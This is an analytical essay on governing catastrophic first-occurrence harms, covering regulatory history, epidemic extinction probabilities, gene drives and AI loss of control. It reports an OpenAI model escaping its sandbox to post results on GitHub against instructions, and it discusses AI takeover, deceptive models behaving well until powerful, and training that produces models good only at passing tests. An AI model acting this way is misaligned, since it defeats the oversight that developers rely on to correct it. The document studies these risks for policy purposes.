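# Governing harms whose first occurrence would be catastrophic

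## What is the objection to governing by trial and error?

Governance by trial and error, which some writers call iterative governance, means letting an activity go ahead, watching what goes wrong, and correcting the rules in response. Regulators have handled pesticides, nuclear reactors and many other technologies at least partly this way. They have good reason to, since nobody can work out all the effects of a complicated policy beforehand and some mistakes are therefore unavoidable.

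Trial and error depends on making mistakes, though, and some mistakes may be too big to learn from. People who raise this objection often have in mind a new contagious weapon or a cyberattack that spreads by itself. Such a harm would be a first-occurrence catastrophe if its first real instance were already catastrophic, since people would learn the lesson only through the disaster. If such harms exist, trial and error is a bad way to govern them, and governments may have to ask for evidence of safety before the activity starts. Political scientists argued over this in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly about nuclear power and chemicals. The argument has revived over AI, where a handful of companies release increasingly capable models and have to choose which dangers to look for before release and which to discover in use.

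### How the method works, and what it needs

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States regulated five risky technologies. They describe trial and error as a loop in which officials set a policy, observe its effects, correct for the bad ones, then observe and correct again.

The early history of pesticides includes a complete cycle of trial and error. Growers began using inorganic pesticides on a large scale in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed damage to their bees. Orchardists doubted the claim at first, but they paid attention because they needed bees to pollinate their trees. In a simple, inexpensive test, early entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming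 before spraying, and orchardists quickly took the advice. The correction took up to two decades, but nobody had to foresee the harm.

According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well only if the effects of errors are bearably mild and intelligible feedback comes fairly promptly. Each of these conditions contains two requirements, and the pesticide and chemical cases show how each can fail.

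1. The mistake is bounded. One sprayed orchard endangers the bees of one orchard. A gas that thins the ozone layer endangers everybody at once.
2. Somebody notices it soon. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.
3. Somebody can trace it to its cause. In 1925 newspapers blamed spray residues for an epidemic illness in southern New Jersey and Philadelphia. They were wrong, although federal inspectors did find apples with very high residues.
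4. People can reverse the damage, or afford it. By the 1920s some orchard soils held arsenic at 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep new trees alive.

Knowing about a mistake is also of little use to a regulator who cannot act on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it as separate requirements, and describes a tension between them that scholars have recognised since the 1970s. In the pesticide case, the US Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers about residues on fruit, with little success. Exporters limited the arsenic on their apples after the British government threatened to embargo American produce.

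Even so, Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error had worked better with pesticides than they had thought possible. The long lags slowed the learning but did not stop it. They did not think the method could be enough on its own, because Americans were then using more than sixty thousand chemicals commercially and no agency could wait for problems with each one to appear.

### Making mistakes small on purpose

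A regulator can try to meet these conditions through error-sizing, which means choosing the scale, speed and reversibility of an activity so that its mistakes stay small enough to survive and learn from. Morone and Woodhouse do not use the term, but their main recommendation is similar. When a problem does not suit trial and error, they want decision makers to change it until it does, by protecting against the worst consequences first and then proceeding by trial. Officials can run several alternatives side by side if feedback comes too late, or start with a pilot programme if causes are hard to separate.

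Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that the work would produce new epidemic diseases. Regulators banned the riskiest experiments, graded the rest by danger, and required stricter containment for the higher grades. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios in the laboratory, focusing on the strain of bacteria that most experiments used. As the tests and ordinary experience showed no harm, regulators relaxed the rules step by step.

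Nuclear power shows that regulators cannot always keep the consequences of an error small. Early regulators judged reactor designs by whether the containment building could withstand the worst credible accident. When utilities moved to much larger reactors, regulators could no longer guarantee that the building would hold, so they had to concentrate on preventing accidents. Morone and Woodhouse admit that they have little to offer for problems that combine catastrophic stakes with no usable feedback. Their one working example is the simulator, where pilots and air traffic controllers can make otherwise fatal mistakes without harming anyone.

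Their study has two limits. First, they were explaining a good record, and they allow that the United States may have escaped catastrophe by luck, or that some of the damage had not yet emerged. Second, they looked only at unintended harm from civilian technology. Unlike someone building a weapon, orchardists and biologists had every reason to keep their errors small.

### The quarrel over "trial without error"

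In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to refute a recent article by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, which argued that trying to eliminate risk is futile and counterproductive. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April, Wildavsky (1979) denied that it did. He was arguing against a rule that he paraphrased as "No trials without guarantees against error". In the first chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attributed this rule to the economist David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until someone had solved the problems they create.

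Part of Wildavsky's case is that an innovator can't prove that no harm will occur, because there is always another hypothetical to rule out. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Safety also improves through use, since people find the faults in unreliable first models and make later ones better. Forbidding the first models therefore prevents the safer ones from being developed.

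The rest of the case is that precaution can itself make a society more vulnerable. Guarding against every conceivable danger raises costs until small producers drop out and only a few large organisations remain. When something unexpected then happens, it hits a uniform system that has already spent its spare resources on prevention. Nichols and Wildavsky similarly argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device regulators add to a plant interacts with the other parts, sometimes creating new threats.

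Wildavsky warned in the 1979 letter that "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left." His concern was that theory can supply an unlimited number of imaginary evils. His opponents can accept the sentence and draw the opposite conclusion. If the experience would kill a great many people, one has to work with theory and indirect evidence, however poor they are.

Wildavsky saw a place for both anticipation, which means preventing a harm before it occurs, and resilience, the capacity to absorb a harm and recover. He wrote that the real choice is the balance between them. He wanted society to guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, since leaving everything to resilience would overload it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had earlier imagined a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and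 cause catastrophe. They wrote that we would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which we could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky again agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he holds that resilience is usually the better strategy.

Three Mile Island gives both sides less support than they hoped. By the figures in Morone and Woodhouse, residents within fifty miles received on average less than 1 percent of a year's background radiation. Regulators used what they learned to rewrite their rules on operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. The worst accident in the American nuclear industry's history was therefore a small error in its effect on public health, and a useful one. It is fair evidence that reactors can have small errors, but it is not evidence about technologies whose errors cannot be small.

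Todd La Porte, another political scientist, wrote about organisations that cannot accept the trial and error Wildavsky defended. In 1982 he argued that step-by-step correction suits slowly changing situations in which people spot errors quickly and can remedy them at a reasonable cost. When a technology brings great benefits but only under very careful operation, strong pressure builds for trials without error. In 1991 he and Paula Consolini described organisations, including air traffic control, for which the next error may be the last trial. Their account explains how such organisations have to run but does not rebut Wildavsky. Air traffic controllers manage a familiar activity with a long record of mishaps, which a new technology does not have.

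The two camps therefore disagreed less than their slogans suggest, and Wildavsky's followers in AI policy have kept his exception. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on a technology policy blog, quotes him and argues that AI developers should be free to experiment by default. Yet it reserves the most extreme precautionary controls for harms with features such as high probability, irreversibility or catastrophic scale, and it places autonomous weapons in that class. The two camps still disagree about which harms belong in the exception and who has to show that they do.

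### OpenAI and the lesson of GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, is a prominent defence of trial and error in AI. OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in one discontinuous jump. In that case, a developer could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. The company now expects a continuous series of systems, each more useful than the last, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, a developer releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and improves the safeguards.

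OpenAI is betting that gradual progress alone will do much to keep errors small. If each model is only a little stronger than its predecessor, each new mistake should be only a little worse than the last.

OpenAI, the leading advocate of iterative deployment, allows exceptions to it. The company accepts that the risks of a future model may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and says it may then restrict the model to trusted users or constrained environments, or release only things the model has made. Its *Preparedness Framework* goes further and bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI therefore already has a pre-release gate for the dangers it takes most seriously, meaning a decision point where a product must meet stated safety conditions before it is released,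 or released widely.

OpenAI's 2025 statement started a dispute over how it described the release of GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The statement presents the company's handling of the release as the outsized caution that comes from seeing progress as discontinuous. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Critics called the fear overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The company then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model.

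Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later headed its policy research, rejected that account. He wrote that the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment, and that none of this rested on a belief in sudden jumps. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he read the new statement as treating concerns as alarmist until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called that mentality very dangerous for advanced AI.

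Brundage seems to be right about the history, because a staged release with lessons at each stage is a plain example of error-sizing. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that matters little. The precaution delayed the release by some months, and people have to judge it by what OpenAI knew beforehand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if developers refuse to respond "too early" to an exponential trend, because they go by the effects they can already observe, they will inevitably respond too late.

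Other critics questioned the assumption of continuity. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the same doubt, though its single author does not claim to speak for the whole institute. The essay notes that "continuous" in forecasting means that progress follows the trend, and a trend can be both predictable and terrifyingly fast. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s.

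The MIRI essay objects to OpenAI's treating uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and find out. It argues that if there is a decent chance of human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it, and that scientific honour obliges nobody to run an experiment likely to kill everyone. The burden of proof belongs to the company that says it is building something it may be unable to control. The argument depends heavily on the "decent chance", which the essay mostly assumes. But it is a valid reply to anyone who treats ignorance alone as enough reason to proceed, and it applies to any harm whose first occurrence nobody could absorb, even if that harm falls short of extinction.

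OpenAI has not withdrawn the doctrine. In June 2026 the statement still included the sentences about GPT-2 that Nolan had quoted fifteen months earlier. But the kind of deployment the company uses as its example has become much narrower. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and was being used only by OpenAI staff, under monitoring. In one test, researchers told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed conflicting instructions in the benchmark, spent about an hour finding a hole in the software barrier around it, and posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned this and other failures into new tests, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited use.

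OpenAI took the experience as support for iterative deployment, since its existing tests had missed these behaviours. That is fair, but while the experience is good evidence for trials with few users and a working off switch, it is no evidence for learning by wide release. Even the small mistake was not entirely reversible. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries.

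In August, OpenAI had to consider whether even its internal trials were small enough. It announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest danger level, in Astra, a then unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it did so because developing and testing models inside the company also becomes riskier as they grow more capable.

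### The objection in five steps

Critics seldom set the whole argument out, and it is easy to accept or reject it in one piece. It has five steps:

1. Trial and error works only where errors are small enough to survive and learn from.
2. Some harms have no small errors, because their first real case would already be a catastrophe.
3. Other ways of learning about these harms, such as theory, simulation and safe experiments, are too weak to replace experience.
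4. So society must prevent these harms before the first case.
5. A pre-release gate is a suitable means of doing so.

Each step of the objection can be challenged separately. Learning may not require small errors, since societies also learn from large ones, though only after terrible harm. Whether some harms allow no small errors is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a virus and malicious software. Other ways of learning are not always too weak, since laboratory tests of recombinant DNA provided much of the knowledge that would otherwise have come from accidents.

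The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the first three. It also requires the assumption that prevention is possible and costs less than the risk it removes, which Wildavsky doubted. A reader could also accept everything up to that point and still reject the gate, because a check at release does nothing about a harm that begins while the developer is still testing, or about a dangerous product from somebody who never submits to the check.

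## What would make a harm impossible to learn from at small scale?

The second step of the objection, that some harms have no small errors, covers several claims. At least five mechanisms can prevent a small first case or keep people from learning from it, and a single harm may involve more than one.

1. The harm spreads by itself. One infected traveller can start an epidemic, so a small mistake need not cause small damage. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have the same property.
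2. The harm appears only above a threshold. A stack of enriched uranium does very little until there is enough of it to sustain a chain reaction. Some design errors also stay hidden until somebody works at full scale. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo of 1954, whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. More than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure.
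3. An adversary chooses the time and size. Accidents happen at many scales, but an attacker can wait until a large attack is ready. Germany did not stage a small invasion through the Ardennes forest in 1938 to show France where its border forts ended.
4. Nobody can recall the release. The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its parameters, and anybody can keep a copy. If users discover a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can warn people but can't take the copies back.
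5. The demonstration spreads the dangerous knowledge. Anyone who proves that an attack works by carrying it out also tells other attackers that it is worth trying, and perhaps how. The OpenAI model's GitHub posting is a harmless example, since other participants picked up its method.

A threshold or a patient adversary can prevent small cases from happening at all. A harm that spreads, or that nobody can call back, may well start small but may not stay small. Even a case that stays small can leak dangerous knowledge, so that attackers learn from it as well as defenders.

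### How often a spreading harm starts small

Contagion is the standard example of a harm without small errors, but an outbreak can stay small. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of new cases that each case causes when nobody is immune. Even if R is 3, the first infected person may not start an epidemic, because R is an average and that person may infect nobody.

Let q be the chance that the chain of infection from one introduction dies out without any intervention. Suppose the first person infects m others. Each of them starts a new chain, and the outbreak ends only if all m chains die out. If the chains are independent, that happens with probability q multiplied by itself m times, or q^m. Writing p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on for the chances that one case causes zero, one, two or more new cases, and adding up the possibilities, gives

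q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + … = G(q)

G is the generating function of the number of new cases per case. The equation always has the solution q = 1. When R is greater than 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the chance of dying out.

The chance that a single introduction takes hold depends on how evenly people spread the disease. If everyone is equally infectious and only luck varies, the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, with generating function G(q) = e^(−R(1−q)). The probability that the outbreak dies out is the smallest solution of q = G(q). With R = 3, q is about 0.06, so a single introduction nearly always takes hold.

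Many real diseases spread much less evenly, with most people infecting nobody and a few infecting dozens. Epidemiologists model this with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, the dispersion k. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* explains that a small k means very uneven spread, and that the distribution approaches the Poisson as k grows. For this distribution, G(q) = (1 + R(1−q)/k)^(−k). With R = 3 and k = 0.1, the equation becomes q = (1 + 30(1−q))^(−0.1), and q is about 0.84.

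| Spread, with R = 3 | Share of cases that infect nobody | Chance that one introduction dies out | Chance that twenty all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (Poisson) | 5% | 0.06 | practically zero |
| Moderately uneven (k = 1) | 25% | 0.33 | under one in a billion |
| Very uneven (k = 0.1) | 71% | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The bottom row is realistic. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1 if R was between 2 and 3, which would mean that roughly a tenth of infectious people caused 80 percent of the spread. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives estimates of 0.16 for the original SARS virus and 0.26 for MERS. These numbers are shaky because researchers rarely have a complete record of who infected whom. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader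 epidemiology*, leaving out the last known cases in each chain raised estimates of k about tenfold. A tenfold increase from 0.1 leads to the middle row of the table, where most introductions take hold.

Even so, the first cases of a spreading harm can be small. On the very uneven figures, an average of about five introductions die out before one takes hold.

Those five would be hard to learn from. The same equations imply that a chain that dies out contains fewer than two people on average, including the first, and two people with an odd illness may attract no attention. A health official who did notice could wrongly conclude that the disease can't sustain its spread, because five introductions in a row would all die out about 41 percent of the time even with an R of 3. Cluster size is also a poor guide to whether the disease can keep spreading. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using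 Poisson mixture distributions* points out that when spread is uneven, large outbreaks can occur even with an average R below 1, although such chains must eventually end by themselves.

Looking back at past epidemics doesn't solve the problem, because people mostly remember the outbreaks that grew. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* reports that simulated outbreaks often go extinct early when k or R is low. The paper deliberately makes a similar selection among its simulations because its subject is emerging epidemics.

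A deliberate attacker could make an epidemic much more likely than a laboratory accident would. An accident may cause a single introduction, which on the very uneven figures has a 16 percent chance of taking hold. An attacker can make many introductions at once, and with twenty independent ones the chance that at least one takes hold is about 97 percent. Because these would happen together, the failed ones would give no warning of the one that succeeded. The calculation assumes that the attacker has something that spreads, and it leaves out any public health response, which would make each outbreak more likely to die out.

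### Gene drives, where the trial may be the release

Gene drives are inherited changes that biologists build to spread through a wild population. An animal passes a single copy of an ordinary gene to about half of its offspring but passes a gene drive to most of them, so over generations nearly the whole population comes to carry it. According to *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test* (2026), developers are focusing on "low-threshold" drives, which can spread from a small release. Their main target is the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Some drives would shrink the mosquito population, and others would stop the insects from transmitting the parasite.

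Biologists can learn a good deal about gene drives indoors. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014) recommended working where escaped insects could not survive or find mates, or splitting the drive into parts that cannot spread in wild animals. *The Promise and Challenge of Genetic Biocontrol Approaches for Malaria Elimination* describes a drive that spread from a few mosquitoes and wiped out the population in large indoor cages. The ordinary next step would be a small field trial, but nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, according to *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (UA.News).

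In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?* (August 2025), the gene drive developers Lanzaro and Kormos argued that regulators confuse a small contained trial with deployment across Africa, and that a trial is the way to find out how large the risks are. They proposed holding trials on physical islands or on "ecological islands" on the mainland. Their own group has been preparing for one on the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe.

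Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, supports field trials but argues that releasing a self-propagating gene drive "isn't a trial – it's deployment", because one egg-carrying mosquito in a vehicle could cross any barrier. People have also deliberately evaded strict controls, as when someone smuggled rabbits with a lethal virus from Australia into New Zealand. Esvelt writes that the only well-demonstrated way to recall a drive is to release a second one that overwrites the first, which would leave the species edited. He would instead test localized drives, which become common near the release site and then fade over generations.

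Lanzaro and Kormos argue in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* (2025) that the mosquitoes on their proposed oceanic islands are genetically isolated even from those on neighbouring islands. A low-threshold drive still needs some minimum number of carriers to spread, so they consider it highly implausible that a few escaped insects could spread the drive through an entire species. They also argue that a trial with a localized drive "would not be instructive", because it would test a product too expensive to use across Africa.

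A localized gene drive is safer to test because it does not spread indefinitely, but indefinite spread is the behaviour that the developers most need to understand. A trial that more closely resembled the intended product would also be closer to an actual release.

Esvelt seems to have the stronger argument on containment. Lanzaro and Kormos doubt that opponents of genetic modification would smuggle the mosquitoes, but a supporter tired of watching children die while regulators deliberated would have a much stronger motive. Lanzaro and Kormos are right that someone could just as easily smuggle a localized drive, though that drive should fade. They also reasonably doubt that a few escaped mosquitoes would convert a whole species, and Esvelt's short letter does not settle that question.

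Other specialists take positions between the two. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (2018), a scientific working group conceded that nobody can guarantee absolute containment of a low-threshold drive, but still recommended starting in an isolated place. *Assessing the population genetic structure and demographic history of Anopheles gambiae* found islands in Uganda promising as trial sites but warned of continuing gene flow. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* suggested treating field tests of self-sustaining drives as a continuum of expanding releases, because separate phases may be impossible once a drive leaves the laboratory.

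Not all mosquito releases have this problem. In Singapore, researchers released male mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that prevents their wild mates' eggs from hatching. They assigned eight of fifteen housing clusters to receive the insects, and dengue cases there fell by about 70 percent, according to ScienceBlog's *Singapore fought dengue by releasing more mosquitoes*. The effect depends on releasing males twice a week, so the researchers could have stopped the releases if something had gone wrong.

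Gene drives may not be catastrophic. Esvelt allows that an escape might make malaria collapse, and that people might welcome it. He worries mainly about public trust and the years of delay that would follow a scandal. A release that spreads by itself and is practically impossible to recall is therefore not necessarily a first-occurrence catastrophe, and anyone who claims it is must also show that it would do terrible damage.

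### Is loss of control over AI a third case?

Loss of control over AI is a third candidate, along with biological weapons and self-spreading cyberattacks. In this scenario, capable AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and people can no longer stop them. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to have the aims their developers want, sometimes say that developers must succeed on the "first critical try".

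Carlsmith (2024) asked what the phrase "first critical try" adds in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Someone who sips from a bottle of water is, in a sense, making a critical try, since they could never learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. Every existential risk likewise rules out learning from failure by definition, including the risk that a small experiment near a supervolcano somehow sets it off.

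Carlsmith thinks that being unable to learn from a failure afterwards is a reason for alarm only if failure is reasonably likely. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in situations that resemble the real one closely enough. He thinks the main worry about AI is that such practice will mislead people, which needs a separate argument from the claim that nobody could learn afterwards.

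He then asks whether a critical try has to occur. He ties the critical try to the point when AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. A single system or a group of systems able to coordinate might have this advantage. Several systems might also overwhelm people by seeking power separately. If two such attempts came six months apart, people could contain the first and learn from it before the second, but if they came a few days apart, people would have much less time.

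Carlsmith argues that people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over. He thinks a takeover coordinated among several systems is harder to prevent, because people may need some AI systems to restrain the others. He also allows that the danger may not begin at a definite point. Developers may build a series of systems, each more likely to succeed at a takeover than the last, without knowing when the critical try is under way.

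Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had done much to spread the phrase, and he returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky 2026). The essay does not name Carlsmith. Yudkowsky disputes the claim that developers get more than one try at building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) because they can experiment on weaker systems first. He replies that testing the parts does not make the whole project repeatable. For example, founders can redesign a shoe many times but usually get only one chance to build the company.

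His best examples are space probes. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could repair faults. In 1982, after six years on Mars, it received a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, so NASA could not repair the error and never regained contact.

The Mars Observer mission failed in another way, even though NASA could draw on earlier probes and well-understood physics and could test components on the ground. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft after eleven months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapour leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. In Yudkowsky's view, no test on Earth would have faithfully reproduced those months in zero gravity.

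He argues that superintelligence would be worse because people can only survive experiments on systems that are too weak to kill them, and a system that reasons well will know whether it is still that weak. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a dishonest person has every reason to return the ten.

The probe cases support the point about parts and wholes, but they are weaker evidence about the odds of failure. Viking 1 also had only one try, and it worked on Mars for six years. Yudkowsky also uses the example of Germany's attack on France in 1940, but a commenter on the post observed that Germany had only one try as well, and it succeeded. Knowing that a project has only one try is little help in estimating its chance of failure unless we also know how hard the task is and how much the rehearsals differ from it. Carlsmith had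 made a similar point.

The two probe failures were also small errors on a wider view. Engineers were still alive to study them and build other spacecraft, and Yudkowsky accepts that missions of this kind are not one-try problems for humanity. The failures show how a well-tested project can fail, but the space programme as a whole could still learn by trial and error.

The comparison with the ten-dollar loan is more troubling because an AI system, unlike a valve bound for Mars, might deliberately behave well until it has more power. Good results from small trials would then be weak evidence, however many there were. It is uncertain how weak, and Yudkowsky's post gives no estimate. One researcher replied that the disagreement is about how much work with weaker systems can reduce the risk from stronger ones. He expects a substantial reduction, and he did not think the post had given him a reason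 to change his mind.

Carlsmith's account also leaves a gap, because he says what would make a critical try dangerous but declines to estimate how hard it will be to give AI systems safe motives. His moon-landing example also depends on engineers who could diagnose their mistakes. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI development with NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal. NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. The essay contends that AI developers cannot explain misbehaviour in comparable detail, and simply retrain a model until the behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI did work out how its model had got onto GitHub, but it is harder to work out why a model looked for a hole than which one it used.

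The same essay also argues that the harm has a threshold, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. This is plausible if taking over requires winning a contest, because a weak attempt gains nothing. Even so, developers may catch weak attempts and learn from them, as Carlsmith expects.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the phrase more practical by treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. A try is more of a first try the more it differs from everything before it, and more critical the less acceptable failure would be. Developers can make a try less of a first by building tests that resemble real use and that the model does not recognise as tests, or make it less critical by adding monitoring and backup defences to limit the damage from a failure. The commenter remains pessimistic, partly because he expects several critical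 tries. If two independent tries each had a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be five in nine.

The AI developer Anthropic published a plan in 2025 that is meant to allow more than one attempt. Its researchers would look for signs of misalignment, rewind the training to an earlier point if they found any, and try again before releasing the model widely. NASA could not rewind its missions to Mars in this way. But the plan depends on tests that can detect the problem, and repeating the process until a model passes could produce one that is only good at passing. The plan also works only while the means of correction still work, and Viking 1 is a warning that they can fail.

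Loss of control therefore belongs on the list of candidates, but only conditionally. Small failures already occur, so developers have something to learn from. These small cases would be useless only if the systems that could cause a disaster behaved differently, in ways that matter, from the ones people can safely test.

### A checklist for any proposed harm

The questions below apply equally to a pathogen, a piece of software or an AI system.

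1. How likely is the disaster? Without some answer, the claim that nobody could learn from it applies to every extinction risk, however remote.
2. How large would the first real case probably be? The worst imaginable case is a poor guide to this.
3. If the harm spreads, how many introductions would probably fail before one took hold, and would anybody recognise the failures for what they were?
4. Does the damage grow in step with the activity, or does it jump? If it jumps, look for a theory that predicts where, since a record of safe operation below that point proves little.
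5. Does somebody choose when the harm happens, and would they gain by waiting?
6. Can anyone stop or recall it after release? Check whether the failure could also disable the means of stopping it.
7. Who else learns from a demonstration? The answer matters most when attackers can use the lesson sooner than defenders.
8. How does the best harmless test differ from the real event, and would those differences change the result? If the resemblance is close enough, people can learn most of what they need without a real case, even when the answers to the other questions are bad.

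## Are biological weapons such a harm?

Past biological attacks and escapes of dangerous pathogens from laboratories provide small cases to learn from. But most of the attacks used diseases that seldom or never pass from person to person, and the objection to trial and error mainly concerns diseases that spread between people.

### What past attacks and accidents taught

In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials investigated and blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned the truth about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

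Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with plenty of money and several trained scientists, repeatedly tried to attack Tokyo with biological agents in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The police found out about them only after the group had switched to chemical weapons and released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Trial and error relies on small failures like the biological attacks, but at the time only the attackers could have learned from them. Japan banned sarin within weeks of the subway attack but did not pass a law regulating the possession of dangerous pathogens until 2006.

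People learned more from the anthrax letters of 2001 because everybody noticed them. Someone posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. Congress soon required background checks for anyone handling the most dangerous pathogens, and the government spent heavily on drugs, vaccines and sensors. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. An independent scientific panel later judged that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attack came from an insider, and part of the response increased that danger by funding more laboratories to work on dangerous pathogens, which gave more people access to them.

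Accidents can be just as hard to trace. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the military cause only in 1992.

Some laboratory accidents have involved contagious diseases, and these are more useful for judging the objection.

- In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. Her mother caught it and survived, and the outbreak ended there. Other laboratories then destroyed or handed over their stocks until only two in the world officially held the virus.
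- In 2003 and 2004 laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS. Only the Beijing escape led to further spread, with nine cases and one death.
- In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared two decades earlier came back almost unchanged and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The strain was fairly mild, but one common estimate puts the deaths at about 700,000.

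An accident with a contagious disease can therefore stay small, and people can learn from it. But doctors in Birmingham had a smallpox vaccine, and doctors in Beijing knew what to look for because they had seen a SARS epidemic the year before. Doctors would have neither advantage with a new disease.

### Why the lessons carry over only partly

The number of victims in an anthrax attack depends roughly on how much the attacker releases and how many people come into contact with it. Twice as many letters might cause about twice as many victims. An attacker with a contagious disease doesn't have to reach each victim, and the eventual damage depends much more on how the disease spreads and how quickly health officials respond. It also depends on how many times the disease is separately introduced, as the equations for outbreaks showed.

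Some lessons do carry over. We can learn something about insiders from the anthrax case, and Oregon and Sverdlovsk show how easily investigators can settle on the wrong cause. Aum shows that a few people may want to kill indiscriminately, even though a contagious weapon would also endanger them and their own side. That danger has probably discouraged most groups, but it's hard to infer much from so few cases.

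Past attacks provide little evidence of how well a society would cope with a contagious one. Natural epidemics are a better guide. Governments learned a great deal from COVID-19 about making vaccines quickly, tracking variants and keeping hospitals running, and those lessons would help against a deliberate release. Natural epidemics are a less useful guide if an attacker picks a pathogen that existing defences handle badly.

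### What a laboratory trial found about AI help

Much of the recent worry is that AI could help people make a biological weapon when they lack the skill to do it themselves. Researchers use the term uplift for how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the best alternative tools. They can measure it without an attack by giving people harmless tasks that need similar skills.

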